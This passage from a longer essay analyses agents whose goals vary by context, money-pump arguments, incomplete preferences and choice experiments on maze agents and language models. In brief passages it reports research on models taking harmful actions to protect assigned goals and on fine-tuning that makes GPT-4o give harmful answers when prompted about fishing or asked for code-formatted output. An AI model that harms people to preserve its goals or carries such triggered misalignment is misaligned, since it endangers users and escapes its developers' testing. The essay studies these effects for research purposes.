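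An agent that maximises V accepts the switch, because by its own standard B is the right goal for context 2. It will save resources for that context if they will do more good there. An agent that cares only about what happens before the switch also accepts it, but it won't prepare for it and may use up all its resources first.

If the profit-maximising company expected a disaster nearby, it could forbid its staff to spend money on relief, set up an emergency fund, or do nothing. Kokotajlo's company does nothing, so either it cares only about the present or it did not expect the switch in goals.

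In a bargain, the agent accepts the trade in context 1 on the understanding that it will accept the mirror-image trade in context 2. Both goals gain 0.99, and in these trades the switcher behaves like an averaging agent. But the offers come one after the other. By the time the agent reaches context 2, it already has its 1 of B, and it can save 0.01 of B by refusing the second trade. If it foresees this in context 1, it will refuse the first trade as well.

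The bargain can hold if the contexts keep alternating. Suppose that each offer is followed by another with probability *q*, and that a single refusal ends the arrangement. Measured by the goal it is pursuing at the time, the agent can expect to gain the following by keeping to the bargain:

−0.01 + *q* − 0.01*q*² + *q*³ − … = (*q* − 0.01) / (1 − *q*²)

This is positive whenever *q* is above 1%, so even a small chance of further trades is enough. If each trade cost 0.5 instead of 0.01, *q* would have to be above 50%.

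The agent also has to remember in one context what it did in the other, which a language model often can't do between separate conversations. It might keep to the bargain anyway if it takes its choice in one context as evidence of its choice in the other, much as the copies in the twin prisoner's dilemma can have reason to cooperate.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) studies a related conflict, in which a model can preserve its assigned goal only by causing harm. The experiments hold the conflict fixed and vary how the model responds, from a single word or symbol to a series of actions with software tools. The paper also reviews earlier work on conflicts between values, which found that models have structured priorities that depend on how researchers elicit them. A model's answer to a question about protecting its goal may therefore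 not reliably predict what it would do. In these experiments, though, someone else assigned the goal, and the threat to it did not come from the model's own rule for switching goals.

### The maze agent

The network trained in Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments is a real example of an agent whose goal depends on context. In training, the cheese lay at a random place within the top right 5 × 5 squares of each maze. Kokotajlo summarises what the network learned as a simple rule: go to the top right region, and once there, go to the cheese. On this account, the agent would walk past any cheese it met outside that region.

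Training might produce such a rule because the network had to reach the region and then find the cheese inside it. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks on regions of other sizes, from a single square up to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues report that the networks trained with the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. These networks could do well in training by just going to the corner.

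The main network's behaviour is less clear-cut than Kokotajlo's rule suggests. It usually went to the cheese if it was near, and otherwise headed towards the top right, though it tended to stop short of the corner. The chance of going for the cheese fell as the distances grew. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy of Mini and colleagues' predictions by 6.5 percentage points, while leaving out either of the other two distances lowered it by less than one point.

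An averaging agent could also prefer the cheese when the cheese is near. If the agent discounts later rewards, cheese three steps away can be worth more than a corner 20 steps away, even with fixed weights. But discounting depends only on the number of steps, and Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. An efficient planner would ignore the straight-line distance, because cheese just behind a wall can take many steps to reach. The result suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, although Mini and colleagues are less confident about this effect than about the effect of steps.

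Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers that the network computes from the image. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

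Another change to the network's internal values often made it ignore the cheese, and a further one drew it towards the corner. Both changes still worked when Mini and colleagues made them together, so the two goals seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms. But these mechanisms don't work like adjustable weights, because subtracting the cheese signal made the network less likely to seek the cheese, while adding more of it had no effect.

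Training in mazes doesn't always lead to such dependence on context. Brown and Young's agents had roughly coherent preferences between pairs of objects they had never seen together in training, although all the tests used the same kind of maze.

### Language models in different tasks

A language model's values could differ from one task to another. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life in a particular region, receiving money or preventing a shutdown of the model. The models made these choices either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each of 50 outcomes in each context.

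The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates between outcomes changed more. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts. How much a model would give up to protect its present goals might therefore depend on the task.

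A 2.47-fold change in the exchange rate between two goals is much milder than full switching. If the goals have equal weights in one context, the change moves the weights to about 71% and 29%. The switcher in the missed-trade test changes its rate by a factor of more than 10,000. Some of the 2.47-fold change may be noise, because the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if nothing real has changed. But noise is unlikely to explain all the effects of context. In a separate experiment on preferences between countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons for one model, while rewording the question did so in 10%.

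Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in what a model values from changes in what it thinks the user expects. A model that always aims to write what its readers want will still give different answers in a Reddit post and a school essay. The choices also had no consequences, so nothing gained in one context carried over to another. To apply the missed-trade test, an experimenter would need outcomes that still counted after the task changed.

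Training can also produce a sharper dependence on context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poisonous ingredients, and the others were harmless. The model gave no malicious or harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were malicious or harmful.

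They found a larger effect after training the model on a mixture of 90% insecure computer code and 10% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were harmful, but this rose to 25% when it was instructed to format its answers like code. Because the instruction made harmful answers more likely but not certain, this model combines switching with sampling. A developer who tested it only with ordinary questions would have seen almost no harmful behaviour.

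## Whether an agent with several goals can be exploited

An agent that switches goals by context can miss good trades even when nobody is trying to exploit it. A trader who knows how an agent combines its goals may also be able to take its money with a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic choosing between three jobs in 1955. This person prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the extra prestige outweighs the slightly lower pay. But they prefer the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. Suppose they start as a full professor. They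 pay the dean $20 to switch to the assistant professorship, $20 to switch from that to the associate professorship, and $20 to get the full professorship back. They have spent $60 to return to their original job, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

### What the argument assumes

Cyclic preferences like these violate transitivity. Gustafsson argues that they are irrational because, in some possible situation, they would lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance every offer it would get. If the agent didn't know the offers in advance, the loss might only show that the trader knew more.

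The dean's method doesn't work on an agent that knows all the offers in advance. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. The trader will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B and a fee. The agent can reason backwards from the last offer, which it would accept. If it exchanged C for B, it would end up with A minus the fee, and it would rather have C. So it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and keeps C without paying anything.

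Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" does work on such an agent. The agent again starts with A, and the trader makes up to three offers, leaving as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B.
3. Exchange A for C.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus the fee, so the agent pays the fee. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson describes a longer version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, had already proposed a pump for agents that look ahead.

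The argument needs six premises:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- An agent that prefers one option to another would give up at least some small amount to get it.
- An agent that has made no mistakes so far chooses rationally, and expects to go on doing so as long as it makes none.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open, and not on those the agent has already passed up.
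- The series of offers is possible.
- If some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Under the last premise, it doesn't matter how likely the agent is to meet such a trader. The conclusion is therefore about what rationality requires. It doesn't predict that an agent with cyclic preferences will lose money, since the agent may never meet one.

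The fourth premise is the one that critics most often reject. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent with a memory could look at all the offers beforehand. It could then plan to refuse all three and stick to the plan. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when the agent still prefers C to A. Gustafsson considers several accounts of why it would refuse:

- The agent might act against its preference, but that is irrational by its own standards.
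- Making the plan might change its preferences, so that it now prefers A to C. It then escapes the pump only by giving up the cycle.
- Making the plan might leave it unable to accept. In that case it had the extra option of binding itself, which the original problem didn't include, and the trader could attach a cost to that option.
- The agent might care about keeping to its plans, or about not being a money pump, for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this irrational too, because by then the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost.

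A computer program may be easy to bind, because its designer could write a rule that makes it refuse any series of trades ending with less of everything. An agent with cyclic preferences and such a rule could be safe from exploitation in practice, even if Gustafsson is right that its preferences are irrational.

### Three goals that form a cycle

An agent can have cyclic preferences even if each of its goals is consistent. Suppose it gives equal weight to three goals that rank three options as follows.

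| Goal | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The agent starts with A. A trader offers to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and repeats the cycle, charging a small fee for each exchange. If the agent refuses an offer, the trader makes it again. The fee is too small to change how any goal ranks the options. The agent's losses after 300 offers depend on how it combines its goals.

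| Rule | Fees paid |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each offer | 300 |
| Redrawing a goal for each offer | About 200 |
| Committed sampling | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Averaging, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 | 0 |

Under majority voting, each exchange wins by two votes to one, as in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' example with the same rankings. Foresight doesn't help, because the agent has exactly the preferences that the Upfront Money Pump exploits. But if the agent voted once on complete plans and had to keep to the result, it could rule out any plan that all three goals rank below another. That includes paying the fee, because all three goals rank A above A minus the fee.

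A redrawing agent accepts each offer with probability 2/3, because two of the three goals favour it, so it loses two thirds of a fee per offer on average. After about 4.5 offers, it is back where it started and has paid three fees. An agent using any mixture of consistent rankings could not accept each of the three exchanges with probability above 2/3, because at least one of them is a step down in any consistent ranking. Statisticians use this limit to test for such mixtures.

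An agent that redraws its goal for each offer can be exploited even without a majority cycle. If the trader goes round in the opposite direction, the majority voter refuses every offer, but the redrawing agent still accepts a third of them. An agent with only two goals can also be exploited. Suppose the agent in the coin level holds a ticket for the left route, and a trader offers to exchange it for a ticket for the right route and then back again. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent takes 2.5 offers on average to accept the first exchange and 1.67 to accept the second. It therefore pays two fees every 4.17 offers, or 0.48 of a fee per offer.

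Looking ahead doesn't protect the redrawing agent from the Upfront Money Pump either. Suppose each goal scores its best, middle and worst options 2, 1 and 0, and paying the fee lowers the score by less than 0.4. If the agent refuses to pay, it knows that later draws will leave it with B two thirds of the time, C two ninths of the time and A one ninth of the time. This prospect is worth 0.89 by goal 1, compared with 2 for A, and 0.56 by goal 3, compared with 1 for A. The agent therefore pays if it has drawn either goal, again with probability 2/3.

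A committed agent makes at most two exchanges in a run. With goal 1 it keeps A, with goal 3 it pays once for C, and with goal 2 it pays twice to reach B. It always ends with its favourite option, so anything it has bought is worth having by the goal it is pursuing. But if it draws a new goal for each run and keeps its possessions between runs, the trader can collect an average of one fee per run for as long as this continues.

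The averaging agent gives A, B and C the same average score of 1, so it won't pay any fee to swap one for another. If the scores were different, it might pay to move to an option with a higher average, but it would never pay to go in a circle, because each option has a single score and every swap it pays for must raise that score. This holds only if the scale stays fixed. An agent that rescaled its goals for each pair of options would choose as a majority vote would, and could lose 300 fees.

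### A trader who controls the context

If an agent switches goals by context, its exchange rates change too, so a trader can profit by choosing when to buy from it and when to sell to it. Suppose the agent values a tool at 1 in one context and 5 in another, and values money equally in both. It sells the tool for 2 in the first context and buys it back for 4 in the second. The agent counts each trade as a gain of 1 when it makes it, but it ends every round with the same tool and 2 less money. An averaging agent that gives the two valuations equal weight values the tool at 3 in both contexts, so it refuses both trades.

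Even if the tool is more useful in the second context, the agent is like someone who sells an umbrella on a dry day and buys it back at twice the price when it rains. Anyone who planned for both kinds of weather would have kept it. The trader doesn't need to control the context if it changes often enough, because they can wait. A language model's user often does control the context. Dubiński and colleagues changed their model's behaviour by asking for answers formatted like code.

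A switcher with foresight avoids this loss. In the first context, it predicts that it will buy the tool back for 4, so it refuses to sell it for 2. But the trader can make a different offer. Suppose the agent doesn't have the tool and knows that it will pay 4 for it in the next context. By its present valuation, it will lose 3 on that purchase, so it would pay the trader 2 now for a promise not to offer the tool later. The trader then gains 2 without supplying anything, and the agent has no tool and 2 less than if it had refused every offer.

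Gustafsson's argument assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the series of offers, so it doesn't show that this switcher is irrational. The switcher loses money because its earlier and later preferences conflict, though each set may be consistent on its own.

An agent with inconsistent beliefs can also be exploited. If its probabilities are inconsistent, it can accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows how this could happen to a language model trained on a mixture of authors. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from an author who denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time, and the second writes informally 80% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context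 and 0.2 in an informal one. A trader can sell the model a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.8 in the formal context, then buy the same bet back for 0.2 in the informal one. The trader makes 0.6 whether or not the claim is true.

The model's probabilities are consistent within each context, and style was evidence of the author in the training text. Dragonevskiy replies that a user can choose the style of a question freely, so the style is not evidence about the claim. Similarly, in the prize-or-frog problem, a choice that was informative in the records stopped being informative when somebody else made it. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because training doesn't compare the model's answers across contexts.

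Dragonevskiy tested this on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models' probabilities were nearly consistent within one question format. But an opponent who bet across formats, or on both a claim and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training the models against an opponent that looked for such bets cut their losses on negation bets by a factor of about 100. In half the runs, however, the model became consistent by giving uninformative probabilities, until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration.

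In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns, putting each question in a separate session. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. By betting on the two parts and against the whole, a trader could guarantee a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake. Across the models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 19.9%. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. The more accurate models tended to be more consistent, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

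These bets show that a change of context alone can make a model's commitments inconsistent, although the bets were hypothetical and tested beliefs instead of goals. Preferences may be vulnerable in the same way. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models chose coherently on economic content but also responded to irrelevant features of the menu.

### Goals that each hold a veto

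An agent can avoid money pumps without averaging its goals if it accepts a trade only when the result is no worse by any of them. Wentworth (2019) illustrates this in *Why Subagents?* with a committee of two choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds the other topping. The committee would trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both. It would never trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse, because one member would veto the change.

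Nobody can use this committee as a money pump, because each trade it accepts leaves every member at least as well off as before. If a series of trades ended with the original pizza and less money, every member who valued money would be worse off. At least one trade must then have made a member worse off, and that member would have vetoed it.

However, the committee doesn't maximise a utility function over pizzas. Suppose that offering a dollar with either pizza isn't enough to make the member who would lose a topping agree to switch. If the committee gave pepperoni and mushroom the same utility, it would choose whichever came with the dollar. Instead, it neither prefers one pizza to the other nor is indifferent between them. Economists and philosophers call such preferences incomplete.

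Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example. The real-world example is a financial market, where traders exchange goods only if none of them loses by it. The market as a whole has no utility function, because what it does next depends on how past trades have distributed wealth.

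This safety makes the agent miss opportunities. With a veto for each of goals 1, 2 and 3 from the cycle, the agent would keep whatever it started with, since every possible exchange leads to an option that ranks lower under at least one goal.

### Whether the members would give up their vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that these missed opportunities give the members a reason to change the rule. Wentworth now rejects the earlier essay's conclusion, after hearing the counterargument from the researcher Nate Soares. In the new example, John and David score three pizzas as follows.

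| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David would both like to exchange mushroom for pepperoni. But if the only way to do this is to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second. They could sign a contract in which each gives up that veto.

Suppose John and David start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. They then get one offer, anchovy if they have mushroom or pepperoni if they have anchovy. With both vetoes, John's average score is 1.5 and David's is 2. With the contract, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

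This contract would be a bad deal for David if they started with anchovy 80% of the time and mushroom 20% of the time, since David's average would fall from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having John always give up the veto and David give it up with probability 1/4, decided by a single random draw when they sign. They end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20% of the time. John's average rises from 1.2 to 1.4 and David's from 2.6 to 2.8.

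If a committee prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either, some contract of this kind can improve its results, provided the relevant offers can arise. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a utility function can represent the committee's preferences once no such trio of options remains. They conclude that a committee that keeps making these improvements will eventually act as a single utility maximiser.

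The argument assumes that the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote on trades, and that they all expect the same offers. If they expect different offers, they may be able to bet on the difference, as Alice and Bob in effect did over the colour of the cake. Commenters on the post add that contracts can be expensive and some choices are irreversible. If a rescue boat has room for only John or David, neither gains from a contract that gives the other the place.

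Whether the argument applies to an AI system also depends on how its goals are implemented. Separate agents within the system could negotiate such a contract, but if the goals are functions in a planner with a fixed veto rule, a designer or a training process would have to make the change.

### What coherence theorems establish

Many writers on AI safety have said that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that is worse for it than another available one. In the theorem they most often mean, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit some expected-utility function exactly when they meet four conditions, which include transitivity and completeness. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. The veto committee violates this condition. But the theorem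 isn't about trades or losses, so showing that the committee must lose something as a result requires a separate argument with its own premises.

Gustafsson offers one, and his arguments for the other conditions in their full strength rely on it. In terms of the first pizza committee, which now has a pepperoni pizza, the trader makes up to four offers:

1. Pay $1 and keep the pepperoni pizza.
2. Pay $2 and keep the pepperoni pizza.
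3. Exchange it for a mushroom pizza.
4. Exchange it for a mushroom pizza and pay $1.

As before, a difference of a dollar or two doesn't make the agent prefer one topping to the other. Gustafsson reasons that the agent might accept the fourth offer, since it doesn't prefer either outcome. To be safe, it should therefore accept the third, which is the same exchange without the fee. At the second offer, it might then pay $2 or wait for mushroom. The agent therefore pays $1 at the first offer, because refusing could lead to a loss of $2 and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to paying $1.

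But the veto committee would refuse all four offers and keep both its pizza and its money, without acting against a preference. The pump works only on an agent that can't rely on itself to refuse. Gustafsson considers a rule of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it, and accepts that the rule would block this pump if rationality required following it. He doubts that rationality requires this, because he sees nothing irrational in departing from a plan when the alternative is no less preferred. To predict what an AI system will do, though, it is enough to know that the system follows the rule.

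The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends incomplete preferences in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, partly in the hope of using them to build agents that don't resist being shut down. Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a veto that judges each trade by itself. Under Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, the agent rules out any series of trades if another available series is at least as good by every goal and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

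If John and David know that they can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, this rule stops them from keeping the mushroom pizza. They make the first exchange, then either keep the anchovy or exchange it for pepperoni. This avoids the missed opportunity without a contract, and they still have no settled preference between anchovy and either of the other two.

Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose John and David plan to accept anchovy and then accept pepperoni if it is offered, which they expect to happen with probability *q*. John's expected score is 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, compared with 2 for keeping the mushroom pizza. If *q* is at least 0.5, the plan is at least as good for John and better for David, so the Caprice Rule excludes keeping the mushroom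 pizza. If *q* is lower, the plan reduces John's expected score, so they may keep the mushroom pizza.

Agents that don't look ahead may still miss out, but Thornley points out that they won't notice and so have no reason of their own to change. A designer or training process that does look ahead could change them. Even then, completing the preferences helps only if some opportunities are more likely than others. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B. Either choosing A would lead to a better version of B, or choosing B would lead to a better version of A, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Whatever probability the agent gives to each choice, it misses the improvement half the time.

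Wentworth's best reply is that in Thornley's examples the agent never actively prefers to keep its preferences incomplete, and is at most indifferent. Thornley accepts that this indifference is a problem, since even a weak pressure towards completeness might then be enough to complete them. Another commenter suspects that the Caprice Rule gradually completes an agent's preferences, because each arbitrary choice restricts later ones. Thornley replies that this could take a very long time, or never finish, if the agent doesn't face a wide enough range of choices.

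Gustafsson's own standard also favours the veto committee on one point. He treats paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not merely passing up a sure gain, which is all the short-sighted committee does. He supports this with an endless series of offers in which each exchange brings more money, but an agent that accepts them all must give everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever the agent stops, it could have had more by stopping later, so passing up a gain can't always be a mistake.

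### What to expect of capable agents

An agent that loses money at every opportunity gives its designers, and perhaps itself, a reason to fix the problem, but the fix doesn't have to be averaging. An agent that redraws its goal could keep the first one it drew. An agent that switches goals by context could record what it paid for the tool and refuse to sell at a loss. An agent that decides by majority vote could commit to a plan. Training would favour a repair only if these losses lower the training score, and then it would favour whichever repair is easiest to learn.

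Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a very capable agent should look coherent to humans, because it could notice any mistake that we could. It might not think every mistake worth fixing, however. Shah objects that looking coherent implies very little, since any behaviour fits some utility function, even Alice's losing trades of apples and oranges. A robot that only twitches also counts as a utility maximiser, and nobody can exploit it, because it is not trying to keep anything.

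We can therefore call the majority voter exploited only if we also assume that it cares about its money and about which option it ends up with. We can learn whether an agent cares about these things from its design, training or behaviour, but not from a theorem about coherence.

Shah does expect an agent to pursue goals if it contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, since such a function is probably fairly simple. The averaging planner fits this description. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also gives reasons other than exploitation to expect goal-directed systems. They are likely to be economically valuable, and training may produce them unintentionally. Coherence can push a system further towards goal-directedness only if the system already has some goals, and it doesn't determine which goals those are.

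Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a formal model of how an advanced system makes decisions may sometimes matter less than the kind of goals the system is likely to develop. The coin level supports this. An agent that always pursues the coin, one that always pursues the right-hand end and one that averages the two goals are all immune to money pumps, but they take three different routes.

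## What choice experiments show about trained agents and language models

The money-pump examples specified each agent's rule, but an experimenter who studies a trained agent sees only its choices, which often vary from one trial to the next. If an agent picks A over B in 70% of trials, it may have one ranking that it applies with some noise, or it may draw a ranking from a mixture each time. Choices between two options can't distinguish these explanations, because either can produce any percentage. With three or more options, each explanation limits which combinations of percentages are possible across pairs, and some agents' choices fall outside both sets of limits.

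### Three kinds of variable choice

Write P(A over B) for the probability that the agent chooses A when it has to pick one of A and B. An agent with one noisy ranking gives each option a fixed score, adds a random amount to each score, and takes the option with the higher total. If the random amounts are independent and come from the same distribution, P(A over B) depends only on the gap between the two scores, and widening the gap never lowers it. Suppose A has the highest score and C the lowest. The gap between A and C is then at least as wide as either of the other gaps, which gives a condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

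if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ the larger of the two

Under strong stochastic transitivity, an agent that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it choose A over C at least 50% of the time.

An agent with a mixture draws a consistent ranking for each choice, using the same weights whichever pair is on offer. As in the money-pump cycle, each ranking can satisfy at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so their probabilities can't add up to more than two:

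P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

With equal weights, the three goals in that cycle meet this limit exactly, because the sum is ⅔ + ⅔ + ⅔ = 2. But P(A over C) is only ⅓, while strong stochastic transitivity requires at least ⅔. This mixture of three coherent goals therefore looks incoherent when tested against a single noisy ranking.

An agent that samples between just two goals can violate the strong condition. Suppose it draws the ranking A, B, C with probability 0.6 and the ranking C, A, B with probability 0.4. It always chooses A over B, and it chooses B over C 60% of the time. The strong condition requires it to always choose A over C, but it does so only 60% of the time. Its majority choices still follow the ranking A, B, C, so it satisfies the weak condition.

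Other mixtures pass both tests. In the coin level, goal C ranks the routes left, middle, right, and goal R ranks them in the opposite order. An agent that redraws its goal with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore splits 60 to 40 on every pair, which satisfies the strong condition. A noisy ranking also always stays within the limit of 2, because once the agent has drawn the random amount it adds to each option's value, the totals rank all the options. Noise around one ranking is therefore a special case of a mixture of rankings, and researchers can't tell which of the two produced a set of choices that passes both tests.

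A sum above 2 rules out any mixture with fixed weights, but it doesn't rule out coherent goals. An if-else agent could use goal 1 to choose between A and B, goal 2 to choose between B and C, and goal 3 to choose between C and A. If it always picks A from the first pair, B from the second and C from the third, the sum is 3. Each goal is consistent, but the agent switches goals depending on which pair it is offered.

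### Maze agents with consistent preferences

Brown and Young tested whether the choices of agents trained to reach coloured shapes in small mazes fit a single noisy ranking. They trained 12 agents on one object each, using three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, chosen from eight, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in total. The test used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. For each of the 276 pairs, each agent ran 100 episodes in mazes that contained both objects, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first within 200 steps.

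These agents had learned to pursue one object at a time, so training gave them no direct reason to rank objects consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a common version of the single noisy ranking. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

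Most of these agents' preferences therefore fit a single order. But the test checks only which object in each pair an agent chooses more often, so an agent with a mixture of rankings can pass it too. If an agent picked one of two rankings at random each episode, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would follow the first ranking in the majority of episodes for every pair, and scores could correctly predict which object it chose more often. Chance may also explain some of the errors. If the true split for a pair is 52 to 48, the less favoured object is still chosen in the majority of 100 episodes about 31% of the time.

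The scores also show how early goals persist. After training on a second object, the agents still valued the features of the first that the second lacked. If the objects shared a feature, its value rose further, and the agent learned to value the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would tend to value blackness less than if its first object had not been a cross. When the objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final values considerably.

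Training order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and a version that ignored the order did nearly as well. Both versions give each feature a value and add up the values of an object's features, as an averaging agent would. The full model, with 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, also predicted better than a version in which features could interact. The researchers trained each agent with only one random seed and did not compare the model with one in which agents sample goals.

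Suppose one of these agents reaches the red cross before the black ring in 70 of 100 episodes. It might be sampling a goal in each episode, but the objects lie at different distances in different mazes, so discounting could also make an agent with one fixed goal vary its choice, as with the cheese and the corner. Random moves at a fork could have the same effect by bringing the agent nearer to one object. An experimenter could remove the differences between mazes by repeating a single maze from the same starting position. If the agent then always made the same choice, those differences would explain the 70%. If its choices still varied, it might be sampling a goal or just moving with some randomness.

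### Rankings in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a single ranking of outcomes in each of 23 language models (18 open and five proprietary). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers used a procedure that picked the most informative comparisons. They asked about each of these pairs in both orders and combined the answers.

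They then sampled triples of outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The share fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest. A fitted set of scores also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted score a little over 60% of the time.

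*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports similar consistency in a narrower setting. Twelve models chose between imaginary investments, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and answered with a single letter. All twelve preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk. When two of a model's answers implied a third, eleven models gave the implied answer at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave it 85.7% of the time. Random choices would have matched the implied answer half the time.

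The same models responded strongly to features that should not matter. When both options were the same investment, several models nearly always chose the same letter. Adding a third option that was worse than both also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The best score was 0.920, a change of about 17%.

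Neither the Bradley–Terry model nor a fixed mixture of sensible rankings predicts this shift. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds between two options depend only on their own scores. In a mixture where every ranking puts the third option below the others, the agent never chooses it, and the other two keep their shares. Adding the third option must therefore have changed the scores or the mixture's weights.

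In one experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to a single formula with a risk-aversion value of 0.0045. They then estimated the value from its choices on new menus and got 0.00456. Yet the model's answers formed cycles in five of the 120 triples where two answers implied a third. An occasional cycle can therefore appear even in a model that has learned one consistent objective almost perfectly.

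### Whether several rankings fit better

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a model's inconsistencies may come from a mixture of consistent rankings. They tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life of two, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on moral dilemmas. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

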